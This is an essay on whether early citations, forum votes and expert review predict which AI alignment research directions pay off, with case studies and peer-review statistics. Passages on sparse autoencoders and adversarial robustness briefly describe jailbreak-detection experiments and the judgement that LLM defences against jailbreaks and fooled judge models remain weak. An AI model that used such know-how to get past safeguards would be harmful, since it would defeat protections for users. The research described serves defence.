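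The compilers warned strongly against judging research by such rankings. They thought citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance, just as the most discussed topics on Twitter are not the most important ones. They added that papers on the edge of the field, such as those relevant to self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate a ranking. One of them said he would need to know how often safety papers in particular cited a paper, not just its total. That filter would exclude citations from people with other interests, but an analyst would again have to decide which papers are about safety.

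### What young reference lists mean

AI researchers mostly cite recent work, and this tendency has grown. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, measured the age of references in about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. Across four areas of AI, the average age fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. Most of the fall came before 2019. In machine learning, for example, the average was 10.9 years in 2013, 7.8 in 2019 and 7.6 in 2022.

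Some alignment research cites even newer work. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) examined papers about reward models, which score a language model's answers and are a standard tool for training it on human feedback. In papers from 2025, 62.2% of citations went to work less than two years old, and the average cited paper was 3.6 years old. For papers about evaluation metrics, which also score a model's output, the figures were 46.8% and 5.0 years. Gehrmann found the papers by keyword and used at most 300 per subject and year, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

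Reference lists can be young because researchers prefer to cite new work, or because the field is growing and most of the papers available to cite are new. If researchers prefer new work, a paper should get most of its citations early, and an 18-month count should be nearly complete, which would help a funder. But because growth can also make reference lists young, their age alone doesn't show that an early count is nearly complete.

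A simple model separates the two explanations. Suppose the number of papers grows at a yearly rate g, and the chance that a new paper cites any particular older one fades at a yearly rate d. There are then fewer old papers to cite, and each of them is less likely to be cited, so the share of references to work less than two years old is

1 − exp(−2(g + d))

If g + d is 0.5, the share is 63%, close to the figure for reward models. But very different combinations of g and d give this result:

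- If the field isn't growing and interest fades quickly (g = 0, d = 0.5), a paper gets 63% of its lifetime citations in its first two years.
- If the field is growing quickly and interest fades slowly (g = 0.4, d = 0.1), a paper gets more citations each year than the year before. Even if the field stopped growing when the paper turned two, it would have only about 13% of its lifetime citations by then.

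The model is too simple, since it implies an average reference age of two years instead of 3.6. Still, it shows that reference lists with mostly recent papers are not evidence that early counts are complete. The growth rate in the second case is realistic for alignment, where the number of conference papers doubled between 2024 and 2025. Measuring how complete early counts are would require following individual papers over time.

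Researchers disagree about why reference lists have become younger. Nguyen and Eger attribute the change to how quickly the field produces new knowledge and old knowledge goes out of date. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, worry that researchers are neglecting older work that is still relevant. They report that the age of cited work fell even after adjusting for the growing number of papers.

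Their adjustment doesn't rule out growth as the cause. They divide the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, so the measure falls as the number of papers rises, even if the age of references stays the same. They have better evidence from computer science as a whole. References there tended to get older as the number of papers grew between 2000 and 2010, then younger over the next decade. The number of papers alone can't explain both trends, although a change in the growth rate might.

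Gehrmann tests more directly whether researchers overlook useful older work. Research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics address similar problems, but fewer than 10% of the citations in these papers crossed between the two subjects. Gehrmann tried a translation-quality metric from 2022 on a recent benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. For difficult translations from English into Chinese, the old metric was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the better of two much larger language models. It did clearly worse than both on translations into English. This is only one benchmark, but it shows that at least some of the neglected work was still useful.

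Lasting contributions are also harder to define in a fast-moving field. An alignment method might be valuable for three years and then become obsolete because companies change how they build their models. If a method only counts as a payoff when people still use it ten years later, almost nothing will qualify. A funder could instead count a method as lasting if later methods depend on it. But citations are a poor way to check this, because people often stop citing an idea once it has become standard, just as they do when it has failed.

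A short citation window undercounts work in slower subjects the most. In 2022, the average reference in papers on data structures and algorithms, a mathematical part of computer science, was 14.2 years old, almost twice the figure for machine learning. The mathematical direction in the funder's example may well resemble this subject more than it resembles research on reward models. If so, its 30 citations are probably a smaller share of its eventual total.

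### Citations and independent checks

A citation would be stronger evidence that a result is right if researchers usually tested results before relying on them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of such testing in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Four were about training on human feedback, three about testing models for unsafe behaviour, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

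None out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8%, from which Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The interval assumes that the ten papers are a fair sample, and only one person assessed them. A full study of at least 30 papers, with a second assessor, is under way.

The main problem is timing, which a larger sample won't solve. Other researchers usually replicate a result after it has been published, so the original paper can't cite the replication. The pilot shows that these authors reported no outside checks of their central claims at publication, but it doesn't show how often anyone checked the results later. To measure that, someone would have to search the papers that cite each result for attempts to reproduce it. The search would also show the funder how many of the 400 citations came from people who had tested the work.

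## How early attention compared with later results in alignment

A test of whether early attention picks out useful alignment research would compare how much attention many pieces of work first received with how people judged them years later. The closest thing to such a test uses votes from two internet forums where alignment researchers publish.

### Forum votes and later reviews

In its first annual review, LessWrong asked members to vote again on posts from 2018, at least a year after they had appeared. According to *2018 Review*, 59 of the 430 eligible members voted on 75 nominated posts. One reader of the results found a correlation of 0.355 between a post's review score and its karma, which is its total from readers' votes. The correlation was 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down because of its author. By the same rough conversion as for citations, the post with more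 karma did better in the review in about 62% of pairs of posts, or 64% without the outlier.

These correlations may be too low because members voted only on nominated posts, which probably had more karma than most. This problem, called range restriction, may also have affected the British research scores. If karma varied twice as much among all posts as among nominated ones, and the relationship were otherwise the same, the correlation of 0.425 among nominated posts would be about 0.68 among all posts.

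But the correlations may also be too high. Many of the 59 voters had presumably voted on the same posts when they came out, so the review partly measured whether their opinions had changed. People also tended to vote on posts they had read, and posts with high karma get more readers. And karma keeps accumulating, so the totals probably included votes from people who found a post through the review.

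The review scores were also noisy. The median post received 17 votes, and a change of 10 to 15 points in score could move a post about ten places. One member used 465 of their 500 voting points on a single vote of −30.

The relationship between karma and review score seemed to weaken above about 150 karma. One explanation offered at the time was that very popular posts attract votes because they are already popular. Citations show the same effect, known as cumulative advantage. The pattern could also be chance, because so few posts had that much karma.

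Only 20 of the 75 posts were about AI, and some of those were explanations or overviews rather than new research. The ranking also depended on who voted. When the organisers counted only the votes of members of the Alignment Forum, a more specialised sister site, a technical post called "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?" rose into the top ten.

The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, held a similar Decade Review, in which members scored older posts from −9 to +9. In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared the review's top 150 posts with the 371 posts that had the most karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The two rankings correlated at 0.47, but this figure depends heavily on a rank that Young assigned. More than half of the 150 posts were not among the 371, and he gave each of them a karma rank of 1,000, when their real ranks could have been 372 or 3,000. The overlap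 between the lists is more informative. Fewer than 75 of the 371 high-karma posts, or at most one in five, made the review's top 150, though some of the others were probably too recent to be eligible.

The odds on LessWrong look similar. Its annual review now picks about 50 posts, and of the 4,244 posts from 2024, 364 had at least 100 karma. Even if all the winners came from those 364, only about 14% of them would win. That is almost 12 times the 1.2% rate for all posts, but some of the advantage is built in because posts with 100 karma are considered by default. Many of the high-karma posts that don't win were never meant to last, such as fundraising appeals, April Fools' jokes and news of someone's death.

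By the same arithmetic, if few research directions pay off, most of those with a strong early signal can still fail, even when the signal is informative.

In its notice about the review, LessWrong says it hopes the review is "better than karma at judging enduring value". But both are votes by members of the same community, so even a perfect correlation between them would show only that the community had not changed its mind. For eight prize-winning EA Forum posts, the correlation between karma and one researcher's estimates of their value was 0.4. With so few posts, a correlation that large could easily be due to chance.

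### Choosing and scoring the cases

The histories of whole research directions are more relevant to safety. Four are documented well enough to compare early attention with later results: learning from human preferences, sparse autoencoders, adversarial robustness and agent foundations. The first three are well known because many people worked on them at some point. Agent foundations is a prominent example of a direction that never received many citations.

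Suppose a funder had backed the alignment directions with the most early citations. A direction the funder backed is a hit if it paid off and a false alarm if it didn't. A direction that paid off without the funder's backing is a miss. Dated citation totals for whole directions are scarce, so this section uses paper counts and the decisions of research groups instead.

### Learning from human preferences

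Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI systems on human evaluations in 2015. Most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought this was impractical because human judgements are expensive. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of doing it with a manageable number of judgements. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI system playing a game or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the better clip in each pair. A separate model learned to predict their choices, and the system trained to score well with that model.

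In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that he had planned to have a language-model version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ready in the first half of 2018. A prototype from mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up, and the first language-model project was not finished until 2019. A funder who reviewed the work after 18 months would have found a method for games and simulated robots, and a language-model version that was behind schedule.

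Wide adoption came later. OpenAI released InstructGPT in early 2022 and ChatGPT that November, and ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months. The conference count described earlier lists 457 papers under alignment training, the area that includes this work. The same conferences accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022, so at least three quarters of the 457 must have appeared after 2022.

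Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the 2017 paper 15th among that year's NeurIPS papers, based on citations in research papers and patents. But the ranking includes citations made since ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show whether the paper stood out in 2019.

RLHF is now in use, but people disagree about whether it made AI safer. Christiano argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that these solutions share components with more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He also warned against assuming that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

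The main objection was that the method made AI more useful and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a reply to the essay that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, and that most of its success was due to human feedback. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free, convenient chatbot at a time when few people knew how good language models had become. In his view, training on good example dialogues instead would have had a very similar effect.

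Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5% to that. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. He estimated that his own work on human feedback and early language models had brought it forward by a few days. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building general AI.

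They continued to disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to human feedback. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. If Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, that would suggest the method mattered a great deal. But the idea that it was trained this way was an outsider's guess.

InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 citations don't show whether the method made AI safer or merely more profitable, so the case is undecided on safety. If wide use counts as paying off, early attention probably failed to predict the method's success, because a funder looking for the most popular safety topic in 2019 would have chosen adversarial robustness instead.

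### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers once hoped to understand neural networks one neuron at a time. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, reacted to cars seen from the front and also to the faces of cats. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept across many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

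A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the model's internal activity x as a weighted sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training rewards it for reproducing x accurately while keeping most of the weights f at zero. Researchers hope that each pattern d, usually called a feature, will then stand for one concept that people can understand.

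Sparse autoencoders spread quickly after Anthropic published promising results in late 2023. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists new designs and successful attempts to apply them to the largest models. In a progress update, Google DeepMind named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its interpretability team's two main goals.

Researchers couldn't easily tell whether the features were right, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare them with. They could measure how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the model's activity and how few features it needed, but a new design could improve on either measure without being more useful. Researchers who proposed a new design had a reason to cite the earlier ones, so citations could accumulate before anyone knew whether the method helped with anything else.

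In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of usefulness. The task was to detect when a user was asking a language model for something harmful, even if the request came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past the model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

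The competing method was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the model's internal activity, then adds up the weighted numbers. It takes little compute and is much older than sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had expected a detector built from a few clean features to work better on new jailbreaks, since it would be less likely to rely on irrelevant details.

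The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Detectors that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features they did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding relevant information.

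The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison. This slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on the differences.

A single task is weak evidence, and Smith and colleagues said their result alone would not have changed their research direction. But others were finding similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting flaws in datasets. The two teams shared two members, so the findings are not fully independent. The Google DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

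A funder who made a grant in autumn 2023 would have faced an awkward 18-month review in spring 2025. Citations to the early papers would have been climbing steeply just as one of the leading teams was moving on to other work.

Since then, several researchers have questioned whether neurons needed untangling at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training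 data.

The following month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In their companion piece, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

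The case for neurons is still in dispute. Goodfire's paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* reported that one model predicted text almost as well with only about 8% of the neurons in its active parts kept for each token (a word or piece of a word). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 models, allowing each the same small loss of accuracy. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to read, a large model may use too many at once for anyone to follow.

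Sparse autoencoders also remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described them as a valuable tool. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga discusses an experiment in which the usual pipeline, where a language model describes the features, seemed to work just as well on networks with random weights, but blames the automatic descriptions more than the autoencoders.

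Sparse autoencoders provisionally count as a false alarm for the citation rule. They attracted attention as a possible breakthrough in interpretability but have turned out to be one tool among several. The negative results had some value because they helped redirect researchers towards methods that need fewer resources, but a small early grant to compare autoencoders with linear probes might have produced those results sooner.

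Interpretability as a whole would score differently. It also includes linear probes, which Smith and colleagues expected to be useful for monitoring advanced models with little compute. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how the Google DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it could test on concrete safety tasks. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A funder who had backed interpretability broadly in 2023 might therefore still see useful results, even if its most cited method disappoints.

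### Adversarial robustness

In 2013, researchers found they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Such inputs, called adversarial examples, became one of the most popular subjects in AI safety. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), 14 of the workshop's 35 accepted papers were about adversarial examples, five were about interpretability, and five were about long-term safety or making AI systems share human values. Adversarial robustness was also the largest safety topic at the main machine-learning conferences from 2020 to 2022.

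The problem was unusually well defined. In a standard version, an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 3%) of the range from black to white, and the defender tries to keep the classifier correct. Researchers could compare methods on the same images under the same limit.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues assessed the results in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, first posted in February 2025 and published at a conference in 2026. They wrote that after a decade of work, even this simplified problem remained largely unsolved, and many researchers still didn't test their defences rigorously.

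They argued that language models had made matters worse. No limit like 8/255 applies to a jailbreak, because an attacker can write anything. People also disagree about which answers count as harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but it makes mistakes and an attacker may be able to fool it. Automated attacks reliably found the worst cases for image classifiers, but people still found better attacks on language models than automated methods did, so a defence that survived automated testing might not be safe. Companies also changed their models without notice, which made results hard to reproduce.

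The argument rests on six case studies, not a measurement of progress. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, are known for breaking other people's defences, so they have seen more failures than most and are well placed to know how often a published defence fails.

The paper also presents the main objections to its argument. Newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and companies protect users by combining several imperfect safeguards. Progress may also seem slower because researchers have moved from an artificial problem to the real one. Rando and colleagues accepted that defences might be improving against typical attacks, but thought they had barely improved against the worst ones. This difference matters more as models become more capable, because a single successful attack could then do great harm.

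Citations in this area could grow whether or not the defences worked, because a paper that breaks a defence cites the paper that proposed it, and the next defence paper cites both. Rando and colleagues noted that the original tests of some language-model defences had overestimated how well those defences worked, so an early citation might be praise for a result that later turned out to be wrong.

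Adversarial robustness is a false alarm for the citation rule if success means reliable defences. Researchers in the field did learn to test a defence with attacks designed to defeat it, which is a useful contribution. The field might also count as an instructive failure, but a decade without a solution doesn't prove that none exists.

Riedel and Deibel avoided this false alarm by considering why the work was being done. Their 2020 database of safety research left out most papers on adversarial examples under the rule that Steinhardt criticised. A funder who applied that rule would have steered away from the most popular topic in this case, although Riedel and Deibel adopted it to identify safety-minded researchers, not to predict which work would succeed.

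### Agent foundations

Agent foundations tries to work out, mostly with mathematics and philosophy, what good reasoning and stable goals would mean for a system that is part of the world it reasons about, as any real AI system is. Such a system can't hold a complete model of that world, and other parts of the world can change it. Standard theories of rational choice instead treat an agent as separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game.

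Early signals about agent foundations conflicted. "Embedded Agents", an introduction to the subject by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, ranked first in LessWrong's review of 2018. But the conference count included only 27 papers on agent foundations, about one for every 24 on interpretability, so there were few papers to cite work in the field.

Citation counts probably understate interest in the direction because much of the work appeared on forums or stayed inside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant worked. Formal publication could also be slow. Riedel and Deibel mention "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory that was available by 2017 but not formally published until 2020. Anyone who measured its first two years of citations from the publication date would have started counting years too late.

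Agent foundations has not produced a method that AI companies are known to use. Christiano wrote in 2023 that much historical alignment work dealt with problems that human feedback had since solved, and didn't address the important ways human feedback fails. He didn't say which work he meant, but a version of this criticism could apply to agent foundations, since it began before anyone knew that language models would become the leading kind of AI. Its supporters can reply that they study problems that will matter most in systems more capable than today's, and that nobody can yet tell whether the theory will help with those.

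It is not yet known whether the theory will help. The citation rule will have missed a useful direction if it does, but if it never does, the low citation counts will have correctly predicted the result and the forum vote will have been wrong.

### How much four cases can prove

| Direction | Early attention | Later results | Score for the citation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Less than adversarial robustness | Widely used, but its effect on safety is disputed | Undecided, or a miss if wide use counts |
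| Sparse autoencoders | Very high from late 2023 | Lost to simpler methods on several tasks, but still in use | False alarm, provisionally |
| Adversarial robustness | Largest safety topic in 2020–2022 | Its simplest standard problem is largely unsolved | False alarm |
| Agent foundations | Few papers, but first place in a forum vote | No method known to be in use | Undecided |

The rule would have selected two of these directions, and neither has worked as well as its supporters hoped. Even if the two were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the rule's success rate would run from 0% to 84%. But they are not random, because people write critical assessments of popular methods that disappoint them, while a popular method that works may simply become standard practice. Almost all directions that attracted few citations and then failed are missing, because hardly anyone writes their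 history.

Even if early attention were a useful guide, popular directions would tend to pay off less than their supporters hoped. If attention and payoff have a correlation of 0.4, a direction whose early attention is two standard deviations above average has an expected payoff only 0.8 standard deviations above average. That is still higher than the expected payoff of most directions, but lower than supporters would predict if they expected payoff to match attention.

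A fair test would compare popular directions with unpopular ones from the same period. Someone could list every alignment direction active in 2019, count each one's citations by the end of 2020, and ask judges who hadn't seen those counts what each direction had achieved by now. With 30 or 40 directions, the result would still be imprecise, but it would include the little-cited failures missing from the well-known stories.

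## Expert judgement and research taste

A funder who doesn't trust early citation counts could ask experienced researchers which direction is more promising. Their answers would draw on research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. Some well-known researchers have explained how they use it, and several large studies have compared expert judgements with later results.

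### How researchers choose problems

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave the best-known advice on choosing research problems in a 1986 talk called "You and Your Research". He wanted scientists to ask themselves what the most important problems in their field were, and why they weren't working on them. He thought an important problem needed a reasonable way to attack it as well as large consequences, so he excluded time travel, even though it would change the world. He advised scientists to keep a list of important problems and drop everything else when a way to attack one of them appeared.

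Learning from human preferences fits Hamming's advice, because getting AI systems to pursue goals that nobody could write down as a formula was already an important problem by 2016. But someone following that advice then would still have had to guess whether the method could work with a practical number of human judgements, and the experts disagreed about this.

Jacob Steinhardt's advice is about the order in which to do the parts of a project when all of them have to work. He used to start with the easy parts, then reach a hard one that forced him to abandon the whole plan. Starting with the hardest part isn't quite right either, because a long calculation of a familiar kind can be hard and still almost certain to succeed. Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. If a task takes time T and succeeds with probability p, and a failure could show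 up at any moment, the rate at which failures appear is

−ln(p) / T

A familiar calculation that takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success has a failure rate of about 0.009 per hour. An untried step that takes two hours and has a 65% chance of success has a failure rate of about 0.22 per hour, so the researcher should do the untried step first.

When the rates are close, which task to do first depends on the assumptions. Steinhardt compares a 30-minute task that has a 90% chance of success with a four-hour task that has a 40% chance. The formula slightly favours starting with the long one. But if failures only become apparent at the end of a task, starting with the short one saves more time on average (24 minutes, compared with 18).

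Sparse autoencoders are a good alignment example. Suppose a team in late 2023 planned to spend 12 months improving them, with a 90% chance of success, and then one month testing whether they beat a linear probe at some useful task, with a 50% chance. Testing first would save six months on average, while testing last, as the field mostly did, would save almost nothing. Steinhardt also recommends trying simple methods early, since complicated ones often do worse.

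He reports that he made little progress for over a year before he started working this way, and that he then finished a project every four months. He says other changes helped too.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, is more concerned with how people acquire taste. His *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) explains that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. The exercises are meant to provide much more feedback, though of lower quality. In one, a researcher lists ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they disagree about. In another, the researcher watches what happens when other people try ideas from the list. Olah also suggests that researchers ask how their own research community's taste has been wrong in recent years.

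Nicholas Carlini, one of the critics of progress on adversarial robustness, has published a list of his research ideas that could serve this purpose. *My research logfile* stops at 2019, so he could look back on the ideas with some hindsight. He pursued only about one in five of the ideas he had thought good enough to write down. If someone else tries one of the others, he learns how good it was.

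A mentor's rating is only another opinion, and not everyone thinks it helps. Christian Szegedy, who led the 2013 work on adversarial examples, told Olah that most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that everyone had at first called most of his best work useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are rarely asked for advice.

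In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described taste as something people mostly learn from feedback. His definition is broader than Olah's and covers every decision in a project that has no obvious right answer, such as which odd result to investigate or which experiment would settle a question. Feedback on an experiment can arrive within hours or days, but feedback on the choice of a problem takes months or years, so people improve at designing experiments much sooner than at choosing directions. Nanda recommends writing down predictions and studying the ones that turn out wrong. He also warns that researchers usually become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are good.

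His own team got useful feedback of this kind in 2025, when linear probes beat sparse autoencoders in its test, but by then the field had been committed to sparse autoencoders for more than a year.

If Nanda is right, a funder should trust a good experimenter's opinion of an experiment more than the same person's opinion of a research direction. A strong publication record may mostly reflect skill at judging experiments.

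### Which advice anyone could check

Steinhardt's method produces checkable predictions because it requires a probability and a duration for each step. If he gives 20 steps a 65% chance each, about 13 should succeed. Olah's and Nanda's exercises also produce checkable predictions if the researcher writes down an expected result before seeing the real one. Hamming's advice does so only if someone adds a predicted result and a date.

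Even then, the prediction can measure something other than research taste. Paul Christiano missed his 2018 target for human feedback on language models, but the method later became standard. Judging his taste by the missed target would have underrated his choice of method.

Individual researchers also make too few big choices to prove their taste is good. Suppose someone finishes two projects a year for ten years and correctly predicts the success or failure of 14 of the 20. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 48% to 85%, so they could have been guessing. Better evidence has to come from many experts judging many pieces of work, as in peer review.

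### One conference, two committees

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the NeurIPS program chairs, sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Four dropped out, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the other 166, or 26%. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 37.5%. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

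Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. Lawrence's *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) sets out the model behind the estimate. The score that reviewer j gives to paper i is

y = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here f_i is the paper's quality as all its reviewers see it, b_j is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε_ij is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Fitted to about 6,000 reviews, the model gives variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Personal opinion therefore accounts for 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), or about 50%, of the variation that remains after correcting for generosity.

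The objective share may be less than half, because the model treats any agreement among a paper's reviewers as quality, including agreement reached by discussing the paper. With about three reviews per paper, these variances imply that the two committees' average scores should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.54.

Cortes and Lawrence then looked up how many citations the papers had by 2021. They searched for all 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had appeared in other journals or conferences. The correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they found. By the same rough conversion as for citations, the higher-scoring paper was also cited more in about 52% of accepted pairs and 57% of rejected pairs.

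Reviewers also gave each paper an impact score of 2 if they thought it could have a major effect on some part of the field, and 1 if not. Among accepted papers, this score was weakly related to citations. A funder might therefore do better to ask experts about impact than about overall quality, but would need to ask many of them, because the two committees' average impact scores correlated at only 0.27. Reviewers' confidence in their own assessments was more closely related to citations than their impact scores were. Lawrence suggests that papers that are easy to understand both make reviewers confident and attract citations.

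Lawrence's 2024 update found the same pattern with nearly ten years of citations. This is weaker confirmation than a new experiment, because the update uses the same papers and scores, and its citation counts include the old ones. He concluded that the conference seemed good at judging technical skill but not impact.

The analysis can't show whether reviewers recognised the few papers that mattered most, because it uses the logarithm of citations. NeurIPS (2024) gave its Test of Time awards to two papers from the 2014 conference, one of which had more than 27,000 citations. On the logarithmic scale, that paper counts as 4.4 and a paper with 100 citations as 2.0. The correlation therefore gives the difference between them far less weight than a funder hoping for one enormous success would. The awards can't show whether reviewers recognised the most important papers either, because only papers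 that the conference accepted could win.

### Why scores predict less among the best papers

Range restriction could produce the contrast between accepted and rejected papers even if reviewers were equally good at judging both. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, so their scores differ less from one another. Other causes of citations, such as timing and topic, vary almost as much as they do among all submissions, which makes the link between scores and citations harder to detect. Range restriction may also have weakened the correlations between forum votes and later reviews.

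If the correlation among all papers is r, and selection shrinks the spread of scores to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation among the selected papers is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and correlate with citations at 0.30 among all submissions, and the conference accepts the top-scoring quarter. The standard deviation of scores is then 49% of its original value among accepted papers and 73% among rejected ones. The range-restriction formula gives a correlation of 0.15 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones.

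The second figure matches what Cortes and Lawrence found, and the first is higher than their 0.05. But with 414 accepted papers, the margin of error around 0.05 runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, so range restriction could account for most, and perhaps all, of the contrast.

Some of the remainder may come from how the conference chose papers. The senior reviewers who make the decisions can accept a paper with mediocre scores because they see merit in it that the scores don't reflect. If they are often right, the low-scoring papers they accept will be unusually good, and the correlation among accepted papers will fall further.

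A correlation near zero among accepted papers doesn't mean that reviewers can't judge research, since those papers span a narrow range of quality. But it is bad news for a funder choosing from a shortlist of strong applications, where the range is also narrow.

### The 2021 repeat

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it was more than five times as large. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 882 papers that two committees reviewed. The committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random choices. Again, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

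Many of these disagreements were over borderline papers. When the researchers excluded cases where a small change in either committee's decision would have produced agreement, the figure fell to 16%. They also asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the reviewer said the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the reviewer thought the other committee had been right.

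The committees also disagreed about the best papers, which is harder to dismiss as disagreement over borderline cases. Each committee recommended a few papers for a talk or a "spotlight", which the conference uses to highlight papers. One chose 29 papers and the other 25, and only three were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one match. Papers recommended for a talk or spotlight were barely more likely to be accepted by the other committee than papers recommended only for a poster, the usual form of acceptance. Of the 54 talk and spotlight recommendations, 26 (48%) were for papers that the other committee rejected, compared with 51% of the poster recommendations.

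Beygelzimer and colleagues note that choosing which papers to highlight depends on factors besides quality, such as whether a paper will interest a broad audience. In a related survey, even co-authors, who know their papers best, disagreed about which of their joint papers was better roughly a third of the time. Authors also greatly overestimated their chances of acceptance, typically predicting 70% when the real rate was about 26%.

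Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making a conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. Many funders are more selective than NeurIPS. The Alignment Project, for example, funded about 7% of its applications. If two panels' scores followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.55, roughly the correlation measured at NeurIPS, a different panel would choose only around 19 of the project's 60 winners.

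### What grant reviewers can predict

Grant review is a closer test of research taste than conference review, because taste is about work that hasn't been done yet and conference reviewers judge finished papers. Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) score each application, and the agency converts the scores to percentiles, where lower is better. It mostly funds the applications with the best scores.

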